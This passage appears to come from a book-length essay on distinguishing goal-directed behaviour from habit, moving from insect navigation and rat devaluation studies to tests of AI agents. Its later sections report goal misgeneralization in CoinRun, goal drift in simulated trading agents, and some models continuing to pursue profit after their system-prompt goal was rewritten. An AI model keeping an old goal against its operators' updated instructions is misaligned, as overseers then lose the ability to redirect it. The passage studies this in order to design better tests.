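Biologists disagree about what these abilities imply. Some think insects have a *cognitive map*, a single representation of their surroundings that includes the distances and directions between places. Tolman, among others, took a new shortcut between familiar places as the sign of such a map. Other biologists think insects store separate vectors and remembered views, each of which can guide them somewhere, and never combine them.

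The two sides mean different things by a represented goal. On a map, the goal is a place among other places, so an animal that recognises where it is can work out a course to any of them. On the vector account, the goal is a stored reading of the path integrator, measured from the nest, and the animal's only use for it is to compare it with the current reading. Collett and colleagues write the comparison as

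F = G − X + D

where G is the stored reading at the goal, X is the current reading, D is a correction learned from experience, and F is the direction and distance still to go. Neurobiologists have found likely machinery for such comparisons in the brains of flies and bees.

A stored food vector counts as an internal representation in the sense used earlier. It stands for the feeder before the ant gets there, sometimes days after the ant stored it, and it helps select the ant's direction. The home vector is more doubtful, because its zero is the same whatever the nest is like and wherever it is. An ant could have a represented goal on the way to the food and something closer to a thermostat's set point on the way home.

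Some of the best evidence against a map comes from the correction D. Collett and colleagues made ants walk to the food along a channel pointing north-east, then carried them to another channel, which ran north-west, for the return trip. After several days the ants left the nest on open ground heading almost due east, although the food had always been to the north-east. Their homeward runs from the feeder pointed almost due west. The ants behaved as if they had a single vector for both directions and had adjusted it to reduce the mismatch, whereas ants with a map could easily have recorded the feeder and the start of the return channel as separate places. Voegeli and colleagues cite similar training in which, even after dozens of trips, ants never learned the direct course home from the place where the experimenters always released them.

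Rüdiger Wehner, a Zurich zoologist, concludes in *The architecture of the desert ant's navigational toolkit* (2008) that ants don't seem to place their memories of landmarks in an overall coordinate system. He took part in many of the experiments described here, including the 2024 shortcut test, so much of the evidence for the vector view comes from one circle of researchers working on a few species.

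The main case for a map comes from honeybees. Randolf Menzel, James Cheeseman and colleagues displaced bees and shifted their internal clocks, which upsets any compass that relies on the sun. A bee that had only sun-based vectors should then have gone wrong, but the bees found their way, which the group took as proof of a map. Cheung, Wystrach and other insect researchers replied that there was still no convincing evidence of one.

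Voegeli and colleagues answer the more general argument that an animal that gets home from an unfamiliar place must have a map. The skyline changes little over short distances, so an ant can turn until the view best matches one it has stored, then walk that way. This works only as far as the familiar skyline remains recognisable, so distance is useful to vary. They also found that ants that could see no landmarks took a new route between known places, which removes an argument for a map. This does not show that ants lack a map, since an animal with a map could have done the same.

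Voegeli and colleagues suggest a more direct test. The experimenters would surround A and B with distinctive landmarks and let the ants learn them, then carry ants that were just leaving the nest to A or B. These ants' vectors would be at zero and could not guide them, so any that went straight to the other feeder would have to be using a learned relation between the two places. Preliminary and unpublished experiments with *Cataglyphis fortis* gave negative results. That is weak evidence against a map, because Collett and colleagues report that foraging ants tend to head for home when disturbed. An ant carried to A might know where B is but no longer be looking for food. The experimenters would have to show that ants moved in this way still forage before drawing conclusions from a failure to go to the other feeder.

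## Changing the worth of the outcome to tell goals from habits

The ant experimenters moved the ant, the feeder and the barrier, but in every trial the ant still had a use for the nest or the food. James's test has the same limit, because it changes the means and leaves the outcome as attractive as before. Suppose a rat has learned to get food pellets by pressing a lever or pulling a chain. If the lever jams, the rat pulls the chain. It may do so to get pellets, or the sight of the chain may trigger pulling, as it has many times before. These explanations predict different behaviour only when the rat no longer has a use for pellets.

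Psychologists use the word *habit* for an act that a familiar situation sets off whatever its result is now worth. To tell habits from goal-directed acts they use *outcome devaluation*, which means making the outcome worthless to the subject and seeing whether the behaviour stops. (With an AI agent, the experimenter might announce halfway through a task that nobody needs the result.)

### A lever, two foods and an aversion

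Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, gave hungry rats two kinds of food. The rats earned one kind by pressing a lever and received the other regardless of what they did. The two foods came on separate days in one experiment and strictly alternated within each session in another.

The experimenters then gave the experimental group an aversion to the earned food and the control group an aversion to the free food. A common way to create an aversion is to let the animal eat the food and then make it sick with lithium chloride. Finally, the experimenters let the rats press the lever again but delivered no food, which psychologists call testing *in extinction*. In both experiments, the rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the control rats.

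The result is informative because pressing the lever produced no food during the test. If it had still produced pellets, a rat pressing from habit could have tasted something disgusting, learned on the spot to press less, and soon looked goal-directed. Without pellets, the rat can't learn during the test that the lever now leads to something nasty. To press less, it has to combine two things it learned earlier, that the lever brings this food and that this food is bad.

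Unrewarded pressing declines anyway, so the experimenter needs a control group for comparison. Here the control rats also had an aversion, so a general effect of the treatment can't explain the difference between the groups. Adams and Dickinson found in reacquisition tests, in which pressing is rewarded again, that the two groups' aversions were about equally strong. This rules out a weaker aversion in the control group as the explanation.

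### Delivering the outcome whether or not the animal acts

Devaluation changes what the outcome is worth and leaves its link with the act alone. *Contingency degradation* does the reverse. As *Corticostriatal Intrusions*, a chapter on these tests, describes it, the experimenter makes the outcome more likely to arrive anyway. The usual measure of the link is

ΔP = P(outcome | act) − P(outcome | no act)

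In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) let participants press a key once a second. In training, a press earned coins with probability 0.6 and not pressing earned nothing, so ΔP was 0.6. Afterwards, a press still earned coins with probability 0.6, but not pressing earned them with probability 0.9, which made ΔP −0.3. If both probabilities had been 0.6, ΔP would have been 0 and pressing only a waste of effort. Over a 120-second block with the new probabilities, someone who pressed every second would expect 72 rewards, and someone who never pressed would expect 108.

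An experimenter can't run the contingency degradation test in extinction, because the test requires delivering the outcome. A rat may also press less because it is full from the free pellets or busy eating them. Giving another group the same amount of a different free food would help check for this. The degradation and devaluation tests also seem to measure partly different abilities. Molinero and colleagues cite experiments in which rats with damage to hippocampal structures no longer responded to contingency degradation but still responded to devaluation.

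### Belief and desire

In 1990 the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson used these ideas to set a standard for calling an animal's action intentional. The action must depend on a belief that it causes the outcome and on a desire for that outcome. The chapter *Actions and Habits* (2018) connects these criteria to the experiments. Changing the outcome's worth tests the desire. The belief criterion requires that this change affect behaviour through the link between act and outcome. A rat that shuns a lever only because the lever reminds it of bad food would meet the desire criterion but not the belief criterion.

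"Desire" here means only that the outcome's current worth controls the act, whether or not the rat feels anything. But a rat that meets both criteria has an internal representation of the food.

Animals can look as if they believe an act brings food when they don't. Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, describe a pigeon that pecked at a visual signal because the signal had always come before food. The experimenters changed the rules so that a peck cancelled the food on that trial. The pigeon went on pecking, then gradually stopped. Once it stopped, food followed the signal again, and the pecking came back. This happened twice in 40 trials.

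Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff suggested that animals in this situation might still believe that approaching brings food, because some food keeps arriving. Heyes and Dickinson replied that the pigeon starts pecking again just after it has been fed for *not* pecking, and being fed for not pecking should weaken that belief. Their reply seems right about the pigeon. Allen and Bekoff also objected that no single experiment can settle whether an animal has a belief, and Heyes and Dickinson agreed.

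Dickinson and G. R. Dawson found that a rat working for sugar solution changes how hard it works, as expected, when the experimenter makes it thirsty instead of hungry, but only if it has already had the sugar solution and food pellets while thirsty. Otherwise its behaviour stays the same, and an experimenter might wrongly conclude that the rat has no goal, when it simply hasn't learned what the drink is worth to it when thirsty.

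### Whether long training turns goals into habits

The best-known claim from this research is that repetition turns goal-directed acts into habits. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) summarises evidence that rats press a lever less for a devalued food after moderate training, but go on pressing after extensive training. Psychologists usually explain this with two systems, one that weighs outcomes and one that links situations directly to responses and gains control with practice.

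Even in rats, long training doesn't always turn goal-directed behavior into habit. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats that had worked for alcohol for at least 100 training sessions still pressed less after free access to it. Over time, some rats became less sensitive to devaluation and others became more sensitive. De Wit and colleagues also cite evidence that rats that choose between two responses during training stay goal-directed no matter how long the training lasts.

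The claim has held up badly in people. In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues trained 31 people, some for one day and others for three, to press keys for two snacks, each signalled by its own abstract image. Everyone then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. Afterwards the one-day group pressed less for that snack, while the three-day group kept pressing as before.

De Wit and colleagues tried five times to produce habits by extra training and never succeeded. In one attempt, 74 students learned to press foot pedals to avoid shocks to their wrists, with either 6 or 99 training trials. The experimenters devalued one shock by disconnecting its electrodes. Two other attempts copied Tricomi's experiment closely. The table shows how far pressing for the devalued snack fell relative to pressing for the other snack.

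| | Average presses in training | Relative fall, in presses per second |
|---|---|---|
| First copy, one day | 1,897 | 0.66 |
| First copy, three days | 8,642 | 0.84 |
| Second copy, one day | 2,105 | 1.41 |
| Second copy, three days | 11,407 | 1.39 |

If long training had produced habits, the three-day figures would be clearly smaller.

A small difference in procedure may explain the original result. Tricomi's team told participants only on the first day that they didn't have to keep pressing if they wanted no more of the snacks. The one-day group heard this on the day of the test, and the three-day group heard it two days before. De Wit and colleagues repeated the instruction every day. This difference is at least as simple an explanation as a habit, though De Wit and colleagues think it is minor.

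Two larger replications, led by Eva Pool and Rani Gera, also found no effect of training. Most participants in both groups had hardly changed how much they pressed. The researchers concluded that the task forms habits within a single day, so more training has no further effect.

Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) argue in *The evaluation of devaluation* that many of these people still wanted the snack, since they didn't have to eat what they earned and could save it for later. In their own experiment, 107 students earned gold bars and diamonds that counted towards a cash payment. The experimenters then announced that one of the two, such as the gold, would now reduce the payment. Training still made no difference, but this time about two thirds of the students clearly adjusted their behaviour, and most of the rest adjusted it somewhat.

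In the data from Pool and Gera, people whose liking for the devalued snack had fallen least, compared with the other snack, also changed their pressing least. The correlations were only 0.20 and 0.28, so failed devaluation probably explains some of the apparent habits but not all of them. Pleasantness ratings are a rough measure, though, which would make a real connection look weaker than it is. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues are right that experimenters should check whether the outcome has lost its worth for each subject, because an average drop in liking can hide many people who still want it.

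Molinero and colleagues hoped contingency degradation would reveal the habits that devaluation had missed. In their first experiment, 50 people practised one key for 24 blocks and another for 6. When not pressing began to bring more reward, presses per second fell from 0.90 to 0.38 on the heavily practised key and from 0.88 to 0.36 on the other. Two further experiments also found no effect of extra practice.

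People may still form habits but suppress them when they have time to think, as they do in a devaluation test that lets them work at their own pace. Robert Hardwick and colleagues trained people to answer each of four signals with a different movement, then changed the correct movement for two of them. People with more practice made more of the old movements, but only when they had very little time to respond.

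### The goose and the wasp

Some animal behaviour looks more purposeful than it is. A classic example is the egg-rolling of the greylag goose, which Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen described in 1938. When the goose sees an egg outside her nest, she reaches out her neck and rolls it back. If someone takes the egg away halfway, she still carries the movement through to the nest, according to a tutorial from the publisher Macmillan. The usual interpretation is that the egg triggers a *fixed action pattern*, a sequence that runs to its end once started.

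A demonstration on Marken's website, *Fixed Action Pattern*, weakens this interpretation. It simulates a goose that works as a control system, like Powers's people with their cursors, and the simulated goose also keeps moving when the egg disappears. Similarly, a thermostat may keep the furnace on if its sensor breaks and reads zero degrees. The simulation shows that finishing the movement is compatible with control by feedback, but not that real geese work this way.

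Pushing the egg sideways while the goose rolls it would be more informative. If she corrects for the push, feedback guides at least her steering, even if her pull towards the nest continues without feedback. *Taxis and instinctive behaviour pattern in egg-rolling by the Greylag goose* (1938) makes a similar distinction in its title, since a *taxis* is a movement that a stimulus steers.

The other case is the digger wasp *Sphex*, which stores paralysed crickets in a burrow as food for its young. The wasp leaves the cricket at the entrance, goes in for a moment, comes out and drags the cricket inside. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while the wasp is inside, the wasp brings it back to the entrance and goes in alone again. In the version that the philosopher Daniel Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made famous, the wasp can repeat this forty times without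 ever pulling the cricket straight in.

Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced this account to its source and found it one-sided. The French naturalist Henri Fabre did report forty repetitions in 1879, but he also reported that wasps in another colony of the same species pulled the cricket straight in after a few repetitions. Dennett took the story from a 1963 book by the engineer Dean Wooldridge, and Hofstadter took it from a 1968 book in which Wooldridge retold it in nearly the same words. Wooldridge left out a later part of his apparent source, which described an American *Sphex* that broke out of the loop.

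Later results were also mixed. In 1985 Jane Brockmann published the most careful test, on 31 wasps. She moved each wasp's prey to up to 15 different places. Twelve wasps repeated the visit all 15 times, ten pulled the prey straight in at some point, five gave up looking for it, and four did not finish for other reasons. Keijzer concludes that the story misleads people about wasps, and he is right that it isn't true of all of them. But it describes a real tendency, since 12 of 31 is a lot.

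The repeated visits may also be useful. Brockmann thought they guard against prey getting stuck in the tunnel. Walter Teschner, who studied the related genus *Ammophila* in the 1950s, noticed that some wasps go inside to turn round, so they can pull the prey in after them.

Whatever the reason for the visits, they are weak evidence about whether the wasp has an end. Moving the cricket tests how flexible the means are, but it doesn't change the value of a stocked burrow, which most of the wasps keep working towards. The Dutch biologist Gerard Baerends got better evidence about the end by replacing the burrows of another *Ammophila* species with plaster nests, so that he could change the number of caterpillars inside. After inspecting a nest, the wasp adjusted how much food it brought, and the adjustment sometimes lasted until the next day. Wasps of this species had repeated the entrance routine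 up to twenty times when he moved their prey. The same animal can be rigid about one step and still respond to whether the result of the whole job is needed.

### What each kind of behaviour predicts

The table compares three possibilities for an animal that has often used one act to obtain an outcome. A *fixed sequence* here means a series of movements that runs to its end once triggered. The predictions for goals and habits when the outcome changes follow *The three principles of action*, a paper on how rats choose between actions.

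| Change | Goal | Habit | Fixed sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked route, with another open | Takes the other route | Repeats the usual act, unless the scene sets off another learned act | Runs through the usual movements |
| Devalued outcome, tested with none delivered | Does much less from the start | Carries on, fading slowly | Carries on whenever the trigger appears |
| Outcome that comes anyway | Does less | Carries on, at least for a while | Carries on |
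| Goal object removed partway | Stops or searches | Carries on while the cue is present | Finishes the movement |

Blocking the route distinguishes a goal from a habit only if the animal has no habit that fits the other route. Devaluation doesn't have this problem, but it can't distinguish a habit from a fixed sequence. Removing the object may distinguish a habit from a fixed sequence if the object cues the habit and the animal can tell that the object is gone.

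An experiment could add devaluation to James's test, which only blocks a route to the outcome. The experimenter would train rats to get pellets by lever and by chain, jam the lever, and confirm that they switch to the chain. The experimenter would then devalue the pellets away from the apparatus and put the rats back with the lever still jammed and the chain no longer delivering food. A rat that was after pellets should now leave the chain alone, while a rat with two habits should pull it. The experiment may seldom find habits, though, because training rats on two responses seems to help keep them goal-directed.

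## Changing an AI agent's environment in the middle of a task

An *AI agent* is an AI system that acts in steps in a game, on a computer or in some other environment, and sees the result of each step before it takes the next. Like a rat, it can learn a routine that works without being aimed at the outcome. But an experimenter can save an agent halfway through a task, copy it, change one thing for one copy and leave the other alone, which nobody can do with a rat.

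### The agent that ran past the coin

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles to a coin at the far right, so it always reaches the coin and the end of the level together. The coin is the only source of reward, according to *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which introduced the game. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on the game by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that leads to reward, and then put the coin in random places. The agents got past the obstacles as competently as before, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The desert ants that ran past their own nest entrance made a similar mistake.

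Langosco and colleagues use the term *goal misgeneralization* for cases where an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but appears to pursue something other than what its training rewarded.

Moving the coin ruled out "get the coin" but left at least two candidates, "move right" and "reach the wall at the end". To distinguish them, the researchers made the end wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and ran through it every time, which favours "move right". But the network's critic, which estimates how much reward is coming, gave its highest estimate just before the wall. The critic and the part that chose the moves had learned different things, so there may be no single goal to attribute to the whole system.

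The success rate alone would not have shown this. In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up paper named after the game, a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the standard agent may have gained those 3.63 points simply because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

More varied training largely fixes the problem. Langosco and colleagues found a great improvement when they placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level later collected coins anywhere. In the 2023 follow-up, an agent that kept learning in the changed levels, without any information about reward, went back for a coin in a situation where the standard agent stayed stuck.

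Langosco and colleagues found similar failures in other games. In one, the agent earned reward only by opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was useful. When the researchers tested the agent on levels with twice as many keys as chests, it still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. It occasionally tried to collect the key icons in the corner of the screen, which showed the keys it was carrying.

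They also showed that an agent heading for the wrong place differs from one that has memorised a route. In a small grid, they compared how well each path fitted an agent with some goal and how well it fitted a *device*, a fixed rule with no goal. An agent that went reliably to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed. One that had memorised its moves and got stuck when the starting point changed had a probability of 0.07. The calculation soon becomes impractical in larger environments.

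In all these tests the researchers changed the levels before the run began. Changing them halfway through would have made little difference, because these networks respond only to the current screen. But an agent built on a language model usually works from a written record of the task so far, including its own earlier steps. Because language models tend to continue patterns in their input, such an agent can pick up a routine within a single task, and changing the environment mid-task can show whether it has.

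### Making one change after the agent has committed

Suppose someone asks an agent to enter March's total sales in a shared report, and the agent starts opening March's invoices one at a time with a file-reading tool. A test of whether the agent is pursuing that total could go as follows.

1. Write down the candidate end and its rivals. Here the candidate is "the report shows the correct total". One rival is "every invoice has been opened", and another is "the user has received a message that the work is finished".
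2. Let the agent commit to a route. Decide beforehand what counts as commitment, such as opening five invoices in a row. If the change comes earlier, the agent may have no routine to abandon.
3. Save the run at that point and make copies. Some continue unchanged, some get a sham change and some get the real one. Use several copies of each kind, because a language model can act differently from the same starting point.
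4. Make one change, and check that the agent can find out about it. Where the test requires another route, check that it works.
5. Let every copy run to the same step limit. Record what happened in the files, because the agent's own account of what it did may be wrong.

The table gives six possible changes and what we should expect to see.

| Change | In the example | Agent pursuing the total | Agent following its routine |
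|---|---|---|---|
| Block the route | The invoice folder locks, but an archive has copies | Opens the archive | Keeps asking for the locked files |
| Disable a tool | The file reader fails, but a search tool also shows the text of files | Reads the invoices with the search tool | Keeps calling the file reader |
| Move the goal object | The report moves to another folder | Finds the report and fills it in | Writes the total in the old place |
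| Deliver the outcome by other means | A colleague enters the correct total | Checks the figure and stops | Opens the remaining invoices and enters the total again |
| Remove the reason for wanting it | The user cancels the report | Stops | Carries on |
| Keep the cues and change the outcome | The folder looks the same but now holds April's invoices | Notices the dates and looks for March's | Adds up April's invoices |

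Locking the folder shows whether the agent has other means, but gives little evidence about its goal, because an agent that only had to open every invoice would also go to the archive. The colleague's entry distinguishes the goal of finding the total from the goal of opening every invoice, because it provides the total while most of the invoices are still unopened.

Cancelling the agent's report is the change most like devaluing a rat's food, but an agent that just obeys the latest message would also stop. To check for this, the experimenter should tell some copies of the agent that a different report has been cancelled. If those copies stop too, they are reacting to the word "cancelled".

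Some agents will carry on because they never saw the change. An agent that doesn't open the report can't know that a colleague has filled it in. Whether the agent looks is worth recording, because never looking is a different failure from looking and carrying on.

### Sham changes and matched difficulty

Any change in the middle of a task adds something to the agent's record, such as an error message or an unfamiliar file. The agent may do worse because of the interruption alone. A sham change measures this effect. If the real change disables the file reader, the sham can disable a calendar tool that the agent doesn't need, with an error message of the same length. If the real change puts a wall across the agent's path in a maze, the sham can put one across a corridor that the agent isn't using. An agent that loses track of its task after both changes is probably reacting to the interruption.

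The detour may also be harder than the original route. Suppose an agent in a maze is 6 moves from the goal when a new wall makes the shortest remaining path 14 moves. If the agent fails, the reason may be only that 14 moves are too many for it. One test is to compare it with agents that start 14 moves from the goal in mazes of the same size with about as many walls. A better test is to start a fresh copy of the agent from the same position in the changed maze, with no record of earlier moves. If the fresh copy usually reaches the goal and the original agent doesn't, the difficulty of the route can't explain the failure, and something in the record must be causing it.

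### A language model on a grid

Arghal, Chen and colleagues used several controls of this kind in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026). They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, the task of moving to a goal square on a grid. The model received the grid as rows of symbols for walls, open squares, the goal and itself, and chose one move at a time. Each grid had 7, 9, 11, 13 or 15 squares a side and one of six wall densities, from an open floor to a maze with a single route between any two points. There were 10 grids for each combination of size and density, 300 in all, and the model attempted each grid 10 times.

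The agent chose worse moves as the grids got larger and more densely walled. The share of its moves that lay on a shortest path fell from 97 per cent on the smallest grids to 79 per cent on the largest, and from 100 per cent on open floors to 67 per cent in the full mazes.

Arghal and colleagues then reflected each grid, rotated it, swapped its rows and columns, or exchanged its start and goal. All four changes keep the grid equally difficult, preserving its size, its density and the length of the shortest path. Across the 300 pairs of grids, they found no significant difference in any measure, and concluded that the agent responds to the task rather than to incidental details of the layout.

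This may be weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose an agent tends to drift right, so it does well when the goal is on the right and badly when the goal is on the left. If the original grids had their goals in random places, reflecting all of them helps the agent on about half and hurts it on the other half, so the average stays the same. Detecting the habit would require grouping the grids by the direction of the goal. The four changes are still a good way to match difficulty in a barrier test.

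The next experiments added keys. In one set of grids, a locked door blocked the way and the agent had to fetch a key first. Another set had a key but no door, so the key was useless. A third had two equally short paths to the goal with a useless key on one of them, and Arghal and colleagues also ran these grids without the key. They did about 100 runs of each kind.

| Grid | Reached the goal | Optimal moves | Picked up the key |
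|---|---|---|---|
| Locked door, key needed | 100% | 98.7% | 100% |
| Key but no door | 98.9% | 97.2% | 17.0% |
| Two paths, useless key on one | 71.4% | 76.0% | 67.3% |
| Two paths, no key | 75.5% | 74.3% | |

Like James's obstacle, the locked door means the agent has to do something else before it can reach its destination. However, the prompt, the text that gives the agent its task, already included the instruction to fetch the key if a door blocked its path. Opening the door shows that the agent can carry out a described procedure in the right order, but not that it would have found the procedure for itself.

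The useless key is a familiar cue that no longer serves a purpose. The agent picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves brought it closer to the key, though such moves were rare on these grids. Any step to another square takes the agent either nearer to the key or further from it, so the baseline for the 75 per cent is probably about 50. On the two-path grids, 67 per cent is well above an even split, but the agent may have favoured that path even without a key. Arghal and colleagues could have settled this by reporting how often the agent took the same path in the runs without a key.

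They suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games because of its training. The association could also come from the prompt. They used the same prompt for all the grids with keys, so even when a grid had no door, the prompt included the rule that the model must pick up the key before opening one. Mentioning keys only in the legend would help separate the two explanations.

They also looked inside the network with *probes*, small classifiers trained to read a particular fact from a network's internal activity. One set of probes, trained to reconstruct the grid, identified about 70 per cent of the squares correctly and placed both the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average, even on the largest grids. The probes were poor at locating walls. After the model had written out its reasoning, the accuracy of the reconstruction fell from about 75 to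 60 per cent, while the accuracy of predicting the model's next move rose from 42 to 66 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

Arghal and colleagues found that, on average, 58 per cent of the agent's wrong moves would have been right if the reconstructed grid had been the real one. They take this to mean that many mistakes come from an inaccurate representation of the grid and not from a lack of goal-directedness. But in the reverse check in their appendix, between 61 and 87 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the reconstructed grid, depending on the grid's size, were right on the real one. The model evidently had information about the grid that the probes missed, so a mismatch between the two grids may be the probes' error and not the model's.

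They also ran the model with the agent or the goal in a different place and copied activity from that run into the original run. Copying the activity at one layer never changed the chosen move in 456 attempts, whereas copying it at all layers always did. The model therefore does not necessarily use a fact at a layer where a probe can read it.

None of these changes happened during a run. The prompts show the model only the current grid and, where relevant, whether it is carrying the key. If it has no record of its earlier moves, it has no routine to change, and moving the goal mid-run would amount to starting on a new grid. A mid-task test would have to include that record. It would also have to avoid full mazes, which have only one route to the goal, so a new wall on that route would block it completely. Hiding parts of the grid would make the task depend on memory, but Arghal and colleagues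 gave this up when even GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model, kept backtracking needlessly and walking into known dead ends. A failure to reroute there would mostly have reflected a lack of ability.

### Why robustness is not yet evidence about ends

In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) disturbed agents doing office work. They used 25 tasks from APEX-Agents, a benchmark of work in banking, consulting and law, and 25 from Toolathlon, whose tasks involve many software tools. They altered one of four things: the user's request, the written procedure, the history carried over from earlier conversation, or the description of the tools. For each, they removed something needed, added something irrelevant or put in something wrong, giving 12 kinds of change. A second language model checked that each altered task still had the same goal, could still be solved and differed from the original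 in only one of the four things.

All ten models did worse. The average score fell from 70.3 to 55.0 on APEX-Agents, a relative loss of 21.8 per cent, and from 25.0 to 18.4 on Toolathlon, a relative loss of 26.4 per cent. Losses on APEX-Agents ranged from 2.5 per cent for Kimi-K3 to 46.6 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The figures for individual models are rough because each model tried each task only once per version, and some solved very few Toolathlon tasks even before any change. GLM-5.2, which had the largest loss on Toolathlon, had solved only four of 25.

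On APEX-Agents, adding irrelevant material lowered scores more than removing or falsifying material did. This is a good argument for sham changes, since irrelevant material leaves both the route and the outcome intact. An experimenter who blocked a route and saw the score fall by 15 points might get a similar drop by adding a few pages of unrelated text.

Xu and colleagues also read through 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash had solved the original task and failed the altered one. In 27 of them the agent never remarked that anything might be wrong, and in none did it suspect the altered material. In one task, it had to work out the value that an acquisition would add, which is the difference between two price multiples times the target company's earnings:

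(17.1 − 4.5) × 466 = 5,871.6

Xu and colleagues deleted the figure 17.1 from the notes of an earlier conversation. The agent could still have found it in a slide deck, where it appeared twice, or asked the user. It did neither, and answered 4.5 × 466 = 2,097. This isn't clearly a failed barrier test, because the agent doesn't seem to have noticed that a route was blocked. We can't tell from this case what it would have done if it had.

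The test closest to disabling a tool used another model, Hunyuan-3-High. Removing a tool from the list reduced its successes by a net one in 19 tasks, while rewriting a tool's description to make it false reduced them by four. A missing tool is easy to notice, but a false description produces no error message. The numbers are small, but they suggest that agents can often do without a tool if they can see that it is gone.

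Robustness of this kind shows that an agent can reach an outcome under difficulties, but not that it was aiming at the outcome, because Xu and colleagues deliberately kept the goal the same in every version. An agent that had learned a routine and ignored everything irrelevant to it would do very well. The coin agent was robust in this sense, since it got through unfamiliar levels with obstacles in new places, but it was not after the coin. Fragility isn't evidence against a goal either, since an agent may fail because someone gave it a wrong number. A study of ends would also need versions in which the outcome moves, happens without the agent's help, or stops mattering, and in which a robust agent should act differently.

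### Goal drift in long tasks

Research on *goal drift*, in which an agent gradually departs from the goal it was given during a long task, has come closer to a mid-task change of this kind. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put language models in charge of an imaginary investment fund. The system prompt, standing instructions that come before everything else, gave the agent one goal, either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it held. Each stock served one goal at the expense of the other. As the agent traded, it received news and emails that favoured the other goal but never instructed it to switch.

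The drift score is the drop in the share of its budget that the agent invests in the right stocks. If it invests 80 per cent of its budget in them when left alone and 60 per cent under pressure, the score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2.

All four models drifted. With profit as the goal and a plain prompt, the scores ran from 0.51 to 0.93. A stronger prompt, which called profit the agent's "one and only goal" and told it to ignore emissions, removed most of the drift. This weakens the case that the models drifted because their goals were weak. Some of the drift under the plain prompt may have come from vague instructions, since a fund manager whose stakeholders complain about pollution might reasonably take "maximise profits" to leave some room for their concerns.

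In the more relevant experiment, the agent's ultimate goal was to cut emissions, but the prompt told it to make profits first, as a means to that goal, until the fund reached a certain size. After that, the reason for seeking profits was gone. An agent pursuing lower emissions should then buy clean stocks and sell dirty ones, as the prompt also instructed, while an agent that had settled into a routine would keep seeking profits. Most models drifted further from the goal the longer the first phase had lasted, and GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs. All the models were worse at selling stocks they already held than at choosing which to buy.

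To find out why the agent drifted, Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase in one variant with a single message of the same length that repeated one word fragment. Most of the drift disappeared, so the distance from the original instructions was not the main cause. In another variant, they replaced the agent's own replies with random strings. The more of these there were, the worse the agent did afterwards, as one would expect if it was copying the pattern of its earlier replies. They call this evidence only suggestive. It is weaker still because an agent that copies random strings can't trade at all, and the score counts that as drift.

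*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the work with newer models, which showed almost no drift over 30 steps of pressure. But when the newer models took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted for 30 steps, Qwen3-235B and Gemini-2.5-Flash continued the drift and usually increased it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal in the system prompt. This is nearly the comparison with a fresh copy described above. The same model, with the same instructions and the same pressure, behaves differently depending on the record it inherits, so a lack of ability can't easily explain the difference. It is less clear that the record works like a habit, because a model may also take it as evidence about what the fund's owners will accept.

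The size of the effect depends on the setting. In a second simulation, agents had to order emergency room patients by insurance status, despite pressure to put the sickest first. After taking over a drifted run, most models recovered much better in this simulation than in the trading one. Menon and colleagues think this is mainly because sorting a queue is simpler than trading. The models might also have responded to the different stakes.

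In their most direct mid-task change, Menon and colleagues replaced the goal itself. After a model had spent 15 steps maximising profits, they rewrote the system prompt, without announcing the change, so that the goal was to minimise emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profits, although the version of Claude that reasons before it answers usually switched. Menon and colleagues say that the models that carried on either did not notice the new prompt or chose to keep the old goal. These models could have been following a routine, or they could have adopted profit as an end that they would defend. One could test this by blocking the usual way of making profits when the prompt changes. A model following a routine should falter, while a model pursuing profits should find another way to make them.

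Some failures in long tasks don't fit a gradual drift. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, describes a test in which agents run a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it fell into a loop and rarely recovered. These breakdowns had no clear connection to how full the model's record was. An experimenter who ran only a few copies might mistake a breakdown for the effect of a change, which is another reason to keep some copies unchanged.

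The persistence may also come from outside the model. A language-model agent runs inside a *harness*, software that carries out its actions, repeats its instructions and decides when it stops. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a separate agent that supervises an unaltered language model and steers it back to its goal when it drifts. Such a system might get around every obstacle in the table when the model alone would not. A harness can also make an agent less persistent. According to *The Horizon Gap*, software that compresses a long record to save space can silently erase parts of it, which is one way goals drift. Experimenters should therefore save the exact input the model had when the environment changed, and run the test both with and without the supervising software.

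## Changing the goal inside the animal or the network

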